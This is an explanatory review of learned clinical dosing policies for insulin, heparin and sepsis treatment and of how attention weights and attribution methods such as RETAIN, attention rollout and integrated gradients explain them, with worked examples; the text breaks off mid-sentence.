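# Explaining learned clinical dosing policies with attention weights and attribution maps

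## What is a learned dosing policy, and what could an explanation of it be about?

A dosing policy is a rule that takes information about a patient and returns a dose, or a choice among a few dose levels. Hospitals already use written policies. For the blood thinner heparin, for instance, staff start an infusion at a dose based on body weight, measure clotting four to six hours later, and then raise, lower or hold the dose according to the result. In a learned dosing policy, a computer works out the rule from past patients' records or from a simulator. In 2016, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford trained one of the first such policies, for heparin, on the records of 4,470 intensive care patients (*Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*). Researchers have since built others for insulin, steroids, and the fluids and blood-pressure drugs given in sepsis.

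Many of these policies are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes. Those numbers don't directly show why the policy chose a dose, so researchers compute explanations, mostly with attention weights and SHAP. Some networks calculate attention weights internally to set how much each time step or measurement counts. SHAP is a family of methods that divides a network's output into contributions from each input. What either tool can explain depends on what the network computes, which differs between dosing systems.

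### Two routes to a dose

On the first route, a network forecasts how the patient will respond to several candidate doses, and a separate piece of software picks one. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, built a simple system of this kind for people with type 1 diabetes, who must inject the insulin that their bodies no longer make. Two hours after a meal, the system checks whether blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL, the top of the target range. If it is, the system runs the forecaster once for each candidate dose, with the same glucose and meal data every time, and selects the dose with the lowest cost:

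$$J = (\hat{g} - 120)^2 + 10\,i^2$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the glucose forecast for 30 or 60 minutes ahead, 120 mg/dL is the target, and $i$ is the dose in units. Suppose the forecast is 200 with no insulin, 170 with three units and 160 with four (invented numbers). The costs are 6,400, 2,590 and 1,760, so the policy chooses four units. The network on this route outputs only the forecast, and the dose depends on how that forecast changes with the candidate dose.

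The second way to train a dosing policy is reinforcement learning. The network learns which doses lead to good results over time, and the trained system chooses a dose directly from the patient's condition. Training requires a way to score what happens after treatment, but no record of the correct doses. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) preferred this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* because the medical literature does not settle what a good treatment strategy for sepsis is.

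### Reinforcement learning for an insulin pump

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, applied the method to devices that link a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and adjust the background flow of insulin automatically. Their set-up illustrates all the basic terms.

The *state* is the list of inputs that describes the patient at one decision. Here it has eleven numbers: nine glucose readings taken at half-hour intervals over the past four hours, an estimate of the carbohydrate still acting, and the insulin on board, which is insulin already given that is still acting. The researchers assumed that insulin fades in a straight line over four hours, so a unit given two hours ago counts as half a unit. The *action* is the background insulin dose for the next step, and the system updates every three minutes.

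The *reward* is a score for each step. Emerson and colleagues used the negative of a published risk formula,

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10 \cdot \left(3.5506 \cdot \left((\log g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right)^2$$

which reaches zero at a glucose of about 139 mg/dL. At 180, the upper edge of the target range, the risk is only about 3.5. At 70, the lower edge, it is about 25. The asymmetry is deliberate, since low blood glucose is the more immediate danger, and it means that the designers' view of what matters sits inside every dose the policy later returns.

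A *policy* maps each state to an action. To find a good one, many algorithms first learn *Q-values*. The Q-value of a dose in a given state is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the patient gets that dose now and the policy makes every later decision:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value in the next state. In the simplest designs, the policy is to give the dose with the highest Q-value. Other designs train a second network that outputs the dose.

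Early insulin policies learned online, by trial and error. One of them needed 7,000 simulated days of practice, which no real patient could safely provide. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of recorded decisions, so the policy learns without trying new doses. Emerson and colleagues trained their policies on doses that another controller had given to 30 simulated patients. Time in the healthy glucose range rose to 65.3%, against 61.6% for the strongest comparison method, with no increase in low readings. But in offline learning, the Q-values for doses that seldom or never appear in the data are guesses, and often too high. The usual remedies keep the policy close to the recorded doses or lower the Q-values of unfamiliar ones, so an offline policy reproduces some of the habits of whoever treated the original patients.

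### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Raghu and colleagues divided the records of 17,898 patients into four-hour windows, each with 48 inputs such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age. For each treatment they made five dose bins, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given, so there are 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses in each window. The final reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not, with smaller rewards along the way for improvement in an organ-failure score (SOFA) and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissue runs short of oxygen. The network outputs a Q-value for each combination,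 and the policy chooses the combination with the largest.

A simulator can show how an insulin policy performs. No comparable test exists for the sepsis policy short of treating patients with it, so researchers turn to *off-policy evaluation*: they estimate how a new policy would have done from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The standard technique, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight, the product over all decisions of

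$$\frac{\text{probability of the recorded dose under the new policy}}{\text{probability of the recorded dose under the clinicians' policy}}$$

and then averages the weighted outcomes. If the new policy always returns a single dose, one mismatch anywhere in the stay makes the weight zero. The stays in the sepsis data that Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, analysed averaged 13 decisions. If doctor and policy agreed half the time, independently at each step, about one stay in 8,000 would count at all. In their experiments the basic estimates scattered over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the values a policy could possibly have. Estimates from a learned model of the patients were steadier but so rosy that they implied no deaths. An explanation of a sepsis policy is therefore usually an explanation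 of something whose benefit to patients nobody has established.

### The records behind the policies

Most studies draw on three public collections. *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction* (Marling and Bunescu, 2020) documents OhioT1DM, which covers 12 people with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks each, with glucose readings every five minutes, insulin doses, self-reported meals and fitness-band data. MIMIC holds hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced its current generation, which includes 94,458 intensive care stays according to *M3*. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the eICU database, which has over 200,000 intensive care admissions from across the United States.

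Researchers often train a policy on one hospital's records and test it on records from other hospitals. For example, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a steroid policy on MIMIC-IV and validated it on eICU. Raghu and colleagues' policy learned from older medical practice because they used MIMIC-III, whose adult patients entered intensive care between 2001 and 2012 (*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*).

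### Why anyone wants an explanation

Developers want explanations to help them catch errors. Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on the sepsis problem and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the algorithm had almost no data on how these patients fare with minimal treatment, it rated that option above aggressive treatment. A clinician would spot this mistake at once, but developers hope explanations will also expose less obvious ones.

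Clinicians have a more immediate use for explanations. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of an HIV care tool, wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient as high risk so that they could decide whether and how to act. A doctor looking at a recommended dose is in the same position. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that Zhongshan Hospital already uses a model that displays insulin doses with explanations, and has done so since December 2022. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) give another reason for explanations in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, where they argue that regulatory approval requires a level of interpretability that black-box models lack.

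### What the explanation explains

The question "Why this dose?" can be about several different things, and charts made to answer different versions of it may look exactly the same.

The output being explained may be a forecast. Taku and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning system for insulin and presented SHAP and a related method, LIME, as ways to explain its dose recommendations, but their plots explain predicted glucose. In one plot, the forecast is 148.7 mg/dL, and the carbohydrates in the meal account for +8.27 of it. This doesn't explain why the system would recommend one dose rather than half or double that dose.

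With a reinforcement learning network, the explained output is often a Q-value, and a map of one Q-value can misrepresent why the policy chose a dose. In an invented example, the network gives a sepsis patient with high lactate a Q-value of 2 for no vasopressor and 4 for a low dose, so the policy returns the low dose. For an otherwise identical patient with normal lactate, the Q-values are 9 and 8, and the policy returns no vasopressor. High lactate lowers the Q-value of the low dose from 8 to 4 because sicker patients do worse under either option, so a map of that Q-value would show lactate counting against the dose. But high lactate is the only reason the network ranks the low dose first, since it moves the gap between the two Q-values (low dose minus no vasopressor) from −1 to +2. To explain the choice of one dose over another, the attribution has to target this gap or the policy's probability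 of selecting the dose.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that applying Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to a value function explains only its predictions, not how the agent behaves or how well it performs. Applied to the policy, Shapley values show what each input contributes to the agent's decisions, but not to its performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate targets, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate model for each target.

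Some explanations of a learned dosing policy are largely about the doctors whose decisions it was trained on. In *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a sepsis network to predict the doses clinicians had given, with the patient's history and eventual outcome among its inputs. To get a recommendation, the user sets the outcome to survival. A map of what drives this network's output therefore largely shows what preceded doctors' decisions in the records. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of offline policies that stay close to recorded doses.

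An explanation could also be about the medical reason, the fact about the patient's body that makes a dose right or wrong. This is what a clinician usually means by "why", and it is the hardest to get from these methods. The records seldom contain it. Nemati and colleagues described a patient who first received too much heparin and then too little, but could not tell from the data whether the doctor had acted on purpose, made a mistake or departed from the hospital's guidelines. Prendin and colleagues warn that SHAP relates inputs to a model's prediction and cannot identify true causes.

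Explanations also differ in scope. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a *local* explanation as one that concerns a single choice of action and a *global* explanation as one that describes the whole policy. A doctor treating a patient needs a local explanation. A global ranking can place an input near the bottom because it rarely matters, even if it determines that patient's dose.

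### Faithful and plausible

Whatever its target, an explanation can look right without being right about the network. The usual form of this distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A *plausible* explanation convinces people, while a *faithful* one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For a dosing network, a faithful explanation correctly identifies what the output depends on. A display that highlighted recent glucose and insulin on board for every insulin dose would satisfy most diabetes specialists, even if the network ignored insulin on board entirely.

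Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people act on it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same worry about deceived users. The worry is realistic. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink."

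Asking clinicians whether an explanation makes sense cannot establish whether it is faithful, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a display that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when the display highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

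They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still does. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so a critic will always find an input where it fails. The practical question is how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. An attribution map might reflect an insulin network's computation well on ordinary afternoons but badly during a rare, steep fall in glucose.

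## How are attention weights computed, drawn and read?

Displaying attention weights takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes them to produce its output. The diabetes studies in this section that display attention weights do so for models that forecast glucose. Their maps therefore explain a predicted glucose value and are relevant to a dose only through that prediction.

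### From scores to a weighted sum

A glucose forecaster might take in the last three hours of measurements, one set every five minutes. In the standard design, as De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, describe it, a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward) turns the measurements at each time step $i$ into a list of numbers, $h_i$. A scoring layer then reduces each list to a single score:

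$$e_i = w^\top h_i + b$$

Training sets the numbers in $w$ and $b$. Next, the softmax function converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

If there are only two time steps and they score 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Finally, the network multiplies each list by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through one last layer to get the forecast:

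$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_{out}^\top c + b_{out}$$

An attention map is a plot of the weights $\alpha_i$. Each time step adds its weight times its value to the sum, so a weight of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the forecast came from that step. Suppose each value is a single number, 0.1 for the first time step and 5 for the second, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The first step adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The map would highlight the first step, although the second adds more than five times as much.

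The weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a time step raised or lowered the forecast. Because they add up to 1, the weight of one time step falls whenever the score of another rises, even if nothing about the first has changed. Each time step has only one weight, so the weights can't distinguish the glucose reading from the insulin dose recorded at the same moment. The recurrent network also carries a memory forward, so the list for 14:00 includes earlier information, and a high weight at 14:00 might be due to a meal at 13:30.

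### RETAIN: a weight for time and a weight for each variable

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN*, a network that avoids the last two problems. They built it to predict heart failure from the health records of about 264,000 patients, and De Bois and colleagues later adapted it to forecast glucose.

RETAIN keeps the recurrent networks away from the values that go into the sum. It converts the inputs at each time step, $x_i$, into a list $v_i = W_{emb}x_i$ by plain matrix multiplication, with no memory of other time steps. Two recurrent networks run alongside and produce only weights. One outputs a weight $\alpha_i$ for each time step, through a softmax as before. The other outputs a list $\beta_i$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which can shrink or reverse individual entries of $v_i$. The glucose forecast is then

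$$\hat{y} = w_{out}^\top\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\beta_i \odot W_{emb}x_i\right) + b_{out}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Once the weights are in place, everything in this formula is multiplication and addition. The forecast therefore splits into one term for each variable $j$ at each time step $i$, plus a constant:

$$\omega_{i,j} = \alpha_i\, w_{out}^\top\left(\beta_i \odot W_{emb}[:,j]\right) x_{i,j}$$

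Here $W_{emb}[:,j]$ is the column of the matrix for variable $j$, and $\omega_{i,j}$ is that variable's contribution, which can be negative. Choi and colleagues noted that $\alpha$ alone shows which visit in a patient's record is influential but not why, so it is better to plot the contribution.

The contribution of insulin does not measure how much the forecast would change if the patient took more or less of it, because the formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed and a different dose would change them as well. The contribution also depends on where zero lies on each input's scale. De Bois and colleagues rescaled their inputs so that the average in the training data became zero, so a glucose reading at that average contributes nothing, however large its weights.

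De Bois and colleagues tested RETAIN on six people with type 2 diabetes, whom they had monitored for about a month each, and on six people with type 1 diabetes from OhioT1DM. The network used three hours of glucose, carbohydrate and insulin data to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 19.5 mg/dL for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The best network without attention had errors of 18.5 and 19.3, and the best decision-tree method 22.0 and 21.4. RETAIN's readable structure therefore added about 1 mg/dL to the error compared with the best network without attention.

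To summarise thousands of forecasts, the researchers took the absolute value of each contribution and divided it by the sum of the absolute values for that forecast. For example, inputs that contribute +30, −20 and +10 appear in the chart as 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. This stops positive and negative values from cancelling in the average, but a reader can no longer see that the second input lowered the forecast.

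In the resulting charts, recent glucose readings contributed most, and readings more than an hour old contributed almost nothing. The contributions of carbohydrates and insulin faded after about 40 minutes. Just after a meal or an injection, however, the event itself and the moment before it both contributed strongly. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020) found the same pattern in an earlier study of five people with type 2 diabetes, *Interpreting Deep Glucose Predictive Models for Diabetic People Using RETAIN*, and suggested that the network uses the last glucose value before the event as a reference.

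Insulin's contribution fades after 40 minutes, which looks odd because injected insulin acts for hours. This may be because once insulin has begun to work, the falling glucose readings already carry much of the information needed to forecast the next half hour. But the network may also be poor at using older data. In their earlier study, De Bois and colleagues concluded from the fading that histories longer than an hour were not useful and recommended shortening them. In the larger study, they noted that other networks did benefit from a longer history and attributed the fading to RETAIN instead. The charts were nearly the same in both studies. The conclusion changed because of the comparison with other models, since a contribution chart shows only what one network uses, which may not be everything useful in the data.

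### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) gave variables and time steps separate sets of weights. They argued that SHAP and similar tools, in their usual form, ignore the order of measurements, and that ordinary attention weights do not distinguish between variables within a time step.

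The first set of weights comes from *variable selection networks*. The model turns each variable at time $t$ into its own list of numbers. A small network takes in all these lists, along with fixed facts about the patient, and a softmax gives each variable a weight $v_t^{(j)}$. The model then processes each list separately and adds them up:

$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

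Separate selection networks handle fixed facts such as a patient identifier, past measurements, and inputs whose future values are known, such as the hour of the day. The weights add up to 1 within each group, so a reader can't compare bars across groups. A variable alone in its group always gets a weight of 1, whether or not it matters.

After variable selection, a recurrent layer processes the sequence, and then an attention layer combines information across time. It calculates scores in the way now standard in transformers, the family of networks behind current language models. Each position in the sequence has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the product of one's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the list length $d$ to keep the scores in a workable range:

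$$A(Q,K) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A(Q,K)\,V$$

Transformers usually run several of these calculations in parallel, known as heads, each with its own values. This makes an average over heads hard to interpret. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a meal and gives it the value +3, and another does the same with the value −3. The averaged map shows the meal with a weight of 1, although the two heads cancel out and the meal has no effect at all. The Temporal Fusion Transformer prevents this by making all $H$ heads share the same values, so that

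$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A_h V = \left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A_h\right) V$$

The averaged map on the right then shows exactly the weights that the layer applies. It still doesn't show contributions, and the recurrent layer still mixes earlier measurements into each value.

### What the Temporal Fusion Transformer highlighted

Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, trained this model to forecast glucose an hour ahead. They used OhioT1DM and a Spanish dataset that has a year of readings from 29 people with type 1 diabetes but no record of insulin or meals. They added inputs one at a time and retrained the model after each addition, so readers can compare the weights with each input's effect on accuracy.

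On OhioT1DM, the most accurate version used every diabetes input, including insulin boluses (doses taken at once, usually for a meal). Its RMSE over the forecast hour was 27.0 mg/dL, compared with 32.3 in an earlier study with the same type of model. In the part of the model that handles the past, past glucose had the largest variable selection weight and bolus insulin the second largest. In the part that handles the forecast hour, the hour of the day had the largest weight and bolus insulin was again second.

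This agrees with what a diabetes specialist would expect, but the retraining experiments show that an input with a large weight is not always useful. When the researchers added the basal insulin rate (the slow background flow from the pump), it received a high weight for the forecast hour, but the forecasts got worse.

The weights over time are harder to interpret. In the best OhioT1DM model, the first of the 96 readings, taken eight hours before the forecast, had about ten times the weight of most readings in the middle. There is no physiological reason for a reading to matter more because it is eight hours old. The window also moves with each forecast, so the first reading falls at a different time of day, and the peak reflects a position in the window rather than an event in the patient's life. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues interpreted the peak as a sign that the model had not learned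 to use the whole sequence properly. They also suggested that evenly spread attention may go with better forecasts. However, the most accurate model had the smoothest curve in the Spanish data but the most exaggerated peak in OhioT1DM.

The best model for the Spanish data used glucose, the person's identity, the hour, the day of the week, the day of the month and the month as inputs. Its RMSE was 32% lower than that of a model using glucose alone. For past data, the day of the month received the largest weight, ahead of glucose. The researchers concluded that the month and the day helped the model learn long-term and seasonal patterns.

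Memorisation could also explain the jump in accuracy when the month is added and the large weight on the day of the month. The researchers cut the year into overlapping windows that start one reading apart, so neighbouring windows share 95 of their 96 readings. They then divided each three-month block at random into training, validation and test data. If neighbouring windows ended up on both sides of that split, the model could do well by remembering what had happened to a particular person on a particular date. In a single year of data, the month and the day of the month together identify the date. The weights would look the same under either explanation, but testing the model on dates absent from its training data would show which is right.

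### Hidden attention in state-space models

Some forecasters have no attention layer, but researchers can still derive something like attention weights from them. *State-space models* carry a memory, the hidden state $h_t$, and update it at each step:

$$h_{t+1} = A_t h_t + B_t x_t, \qquad z_t = C_t h_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ controls how much of the memory survives to the next step, $B_t$ controls how the new input enters, and $C_t$ reads out the result $z_t$. Substituting each step into the next shows that every output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

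$$z_\ell = \sum_{j} K_{\ell j}\,x_j, \qquad K_{\ell j} = C_\ell\left(\prod_{t} A_t\right)B_j$$

The product runs over the steps between the input and the output. *SSM-CGM* (Isaac, Collin and Patel, 2025) uses $K_{\ell j}$ to draw "hidden attention" maps for a glucose forecaster built on Mamba, a recent type of state-space model. It adds up the absolute values in each $K_{\ell j}$ and rescales the totals to sum to 1. For example, if the memory halves at every step, the last three inputs, starting with the most recent, have strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which become weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

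The network never uses these weights, which are computed only for display. Like ordinary attention weights, they leave out the size of the input, and taking absolute values removes their sign. In Mamba the matrices also depend on the inputs, so the weights describe only one sequence and would change if the patient had eaten or moved differently.

SSM-CGM keeps the variable selection networks of the Temporal Fusion Transformer but replaces its recurrent and attention layers. Its heads share values, as in Lim and colleagues' model, so that maps from different heads are comparable. The researchers trained it on 741 people from AI-READI, an American dataset that combines glucose sensor and smartwatch data. Participants ranged from healthy people to those with type 2 diabetes on insulin. With 48 hours of history, its average error over the next hour was 5.4 mg/dL, compared with 5.8 for a Temporal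 Fusion Transformer of about the same size.

In the maps over time, recent history received the most weight on average, but individual participants had distinct peaks further back. Meal flags, stress level, heart rate and breathing rate stood out among the variables. In one participant's plot, the weight on the meal flag peaked when a flag was present.

AI-READI does not record meals, so the meal flags came from another network, which Isaac and colleagues had trained on 45 people to detect meals from the glucose curve alone. It detected 80% of meals, and 72% of its detections were correct. The network processes six-hour stretches of glucose data in both directions, so a flag at noon can depend on afternoon readings. The forecaster also received the flags for the hour it had to predict. Unless the researchers recomputed the flags for each forecast from earlier glucose only, the flags carried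 some information about the values being predicted. That alone could give them a large weight, even if the model had not learned that meals matter.

The dataset also lacks insulin doses, so no map from this model can show insulin as important, even for participants who inject it. Errors were larger for people with diabetes, and the researchers suspect the missing insulin data explain part of this.

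The study also illustrates that attention weights don't show whether a signal raises or lowers the forecast. Heart rate and breathing rate were the two highest-ranked smartwatch signals. When the researchers raised each one well above the person's average and ran the model again, the higher heart rate lowered predicted glucose by up to 5.0 mg/dL on average, while faster breathing raised it by up to 1.2 mg/dL.

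### A hospital model and the lunch hour

Xue, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent glucose management in hospitalized patients*, used attention to connect a glucose forecaster with clinical routine. They collected sensor data from 196 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and trained a network to forecast glucose from two hours of readings and their clock times. Its RMSE was 4.3 mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 10.5 mg/dL for forecasts an hour ahead. Without its attention component, the network's RMSE was 4.5 and 10.6 mg/dL, so attention improved the forecasts only slightly.

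The researchers plotted the weights against the time of day and found high values at 11:18, 11:48 and 12:48. They interpreted these times as the period after lunch, when doctors check how a patient has responded to a meal, and took the match with clinical practice as support for the model. They also found high weights for glucose levels of 12 mmol/L (216 mg/dL) and above.

The evidence for the lunch interpretation is weak. The model had no information about meals, and the researchers inferred the link from the time of day. The two findings may also reflect a single effect. If glucose tends to be high after lunch, a network that responds to high glucose will produce high weights at that time without learning anything about lunch.

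The weights also differ from those in the other studies because they apply to the network's internal features, not to time steps. The attention component, a squeeze-and-excitation network, averages each feature over the two-hour window and then multiplies the whole feature by a number between 0 and 1. Each feature is whatever mixture of glucose and time training produced. Plotting the weights against time of day can show when the network gives its features more or less weight, but not which reading it relied on.

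### Transformers with several layers

All the maps so far come from one attention layer or from a model that allows a simple summary, but many newer networks stack several layers. For example, *AttenGluco* (Farahmand, Rahimi Azghan and colleagues, 2025) first used attention to combine glucose with walking data, then applied it again at three time resolutions. The paper reported better accuracy than a recurrent network but did not include a map.

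Stacking layers makes attention weights harder to interpret because each layer mixes information across positions. After the first layer, the list of numbers at position 5 also contains information from positions 1 to 4. If position 5 then gets a high weight in the second layer, the information drawn from it may have come from any of the five positions.

*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces information back through the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. Each layer also passes on its input unchanged, so the method first averages each matrix with the identity matrix, which represents every position keeping its own information.

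In a model with two layers and two readings, suppose the later reading puts a weight of 0.6 on the earlier one in the first layer and 0.3 in the second. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.3 and 0.15. Information from the earlier reading can reach the final output directly in the second layer (0.15), or by entering the later reading in the first layer and staying there in the second (0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255). The total is 0.405, more than the 0.3 that a map of the top layer would show.

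Rollout uses only the network's attention weights and treats all heads alike. It also gives the same map for every output. This is a serious drawback for a dosing policy, since the map explaining a high dose would be identical to the map explaining no dose. Abdul Rahman and colleagues add that rollout can assign importance to irrelevant inputs. For their sepsis policy, they chose a later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), which weights attention by its effect on a chosen output.

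This method starts from an output $y$, such as the network's score for one particular dose. For every attention weight, it calculates the gradient, which measures how much $y$ would change if that weight rose slightly. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}$$

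Suppose three heads give a past blood-pressure reading weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, with gradients of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.6. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.08, 0.18 and −0.30. The negative product becomes zero, and the average of the three values is about 0.09. The second head contributes most despite having the smallest weight, because the output is most sensitive to it. The third head, which counted against the dose, contributes nothing, so the final map shows only what supported the chosen output.

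The method collects these averages in a relevance table $R$ with one row and one column for each input position. It begins as the identity matrix, in which each position is relevant only to itself, and every layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

After two layers, this gives $R = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$. The table includes the routes through either layer alone and the route through both. To explain a dose, the user looks at the row for the position from which the network predicts it.

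Policies like the one by Abdul Rahman and colleagues need one more correction. Their network treats each item in the patient's history, such as a past dose or a set of measurements, as a token. The network is a decoder, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token is visible to every later one, while the last is visible only to itself, so early tokens collect more relevance simply by coming first.

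The effect is large even when each token spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it. With five tokens, the first has a weight of 1 on itself, the second has weights of 1/2 on each of two tokens, the third has weights of 1/3 on each of three, and so on. The first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 in total and the last only 0.2, a ratio of more than 11 to 1. Abdul Rahman and colleagues therefore normalise relevance by the receptive field, the range of positions that attention can reach. If this means dividing each total by the number of positions that can attend to the token, the first token gets 0.46 and the last still gets 0.2. The bias is much smaller but remains, so a map that highlights the start of a hospital stay deserves some suspicion even after the correction.

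The same bias does not explain the peak at the first reading in the Temporal Fusion Transformer, because that curve shows the weights for a single forecast position, which has equal access to all 96 past readings.

### How to read a heatmap

An attention heatmap is a grid of coloured cells. In the most common layout, each row is a position that receives information, such as the forecast for 15:00, and each column is a position that supplies it, such as the reading at 13:30. Some authors swap the two, and others put variables on one axis and time on the other. A reader also needs to know whether the time axis shows the hour of the day or the position in the input window. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues plotted attention by position regardless of clock time, so a habit such as a daily 13:00 lunch would be spread across the plot.

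In a softmax map, the weights in each row usually add up to 1, so a colour represents a share of that row. Two cells in different rows may be equally bright even though one row's forecast barely moved and the other's changed a great deal. Shares also depend on the number of items in the row. With 96 readings, the average weight is about 0.01, so a weight of 0.05 may look faint but is nearly five times the average. With three variables, a weight of 0.3 is slightly below average. Relevance scores do not naturally add up to 1, and if each panel has its own colour scale, the brightest cell in one patient's map may be weaker than a dim cell in another's.

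Most published maps are averages, and each kind of average loses information. Averaging over heads can hide heads that cancel each other out, unless they share their values. Averaging over patients can produce a pattern that fits no individual patient. For example, if one patient's forecasts depend on readings from 30 minutes ago and another's on readings from 90 minutes ago, the mean map shows two moderate peaks. The individual peaks that Isaac and colleagues found would not be visible in their average curve.

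Averaging contributions over time can nearly hide rare events. An injection that accounts for half of the total contribution in one window out of fifty, and for nothing in the rest, has a mean contribution of only 0.01. De Bois and colleagues addressed this by plotting each input's maximum contribution next to its mean, and by drawing separate charts for the period after a meal or an injection. The separate charts are more useful for a dosing policy, because the forecasts that matter most are those made around a dose.

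## How do attribution methods divide a dose among its inputs?

An attribution method starts from one output of a model, such as a dose, and gives each input a number for its contribution to that output. Unlike an attention weight, the number usually has a sign, and it refers to the original inputs rather than to lists of numbers inside the network. Different methods can give very different numbers for the same dose. An invented insulin rule is simple enough to check them by hand:

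$$\text{dose} = 0.02 \times (\text{glucose} - 120) - 0.5 \times \text{insulin on board}$$

For a patient with a glucose of 220 mg/dL and 2 units of insulin on board, the glucose term adds 2.0 units and the insulin term subtracts 1.0, so the dose is 1.0 unit. Readers can understand this rule without an attribution method, so any surprise in the results must come from the method.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

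The gradient measures how fast the dose changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Here it is 0.02 for each mg/dL of glucose and −0.5 for each unit of insulin on board. These two numbers are not comparable because they depend on the units of measurement. If glucose were measured in mmol/L, the same rule would have a glucose gradient of 0.36. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value removes this dependence and gives +4.4 for glucose and −1.0 for insulin on board. These products add up to 3.4 instead of the dose of 1.0 because the rule also contains a constant of −2.4 that belongs to neither input.

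Gradients also fail where the output is flat. Real software can't give a negative dose, so it would replace negative results with zero. For a patient with a glucose of 140 and 2 units on board, the formula gives −0.6 and the dose is therefore zero. A slightly higher glucose would still give zero, so both gradients are zero and a gradient map shows that nothing matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* to solve this problem. The method draws a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the patient $x$, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies it by the distance covered:

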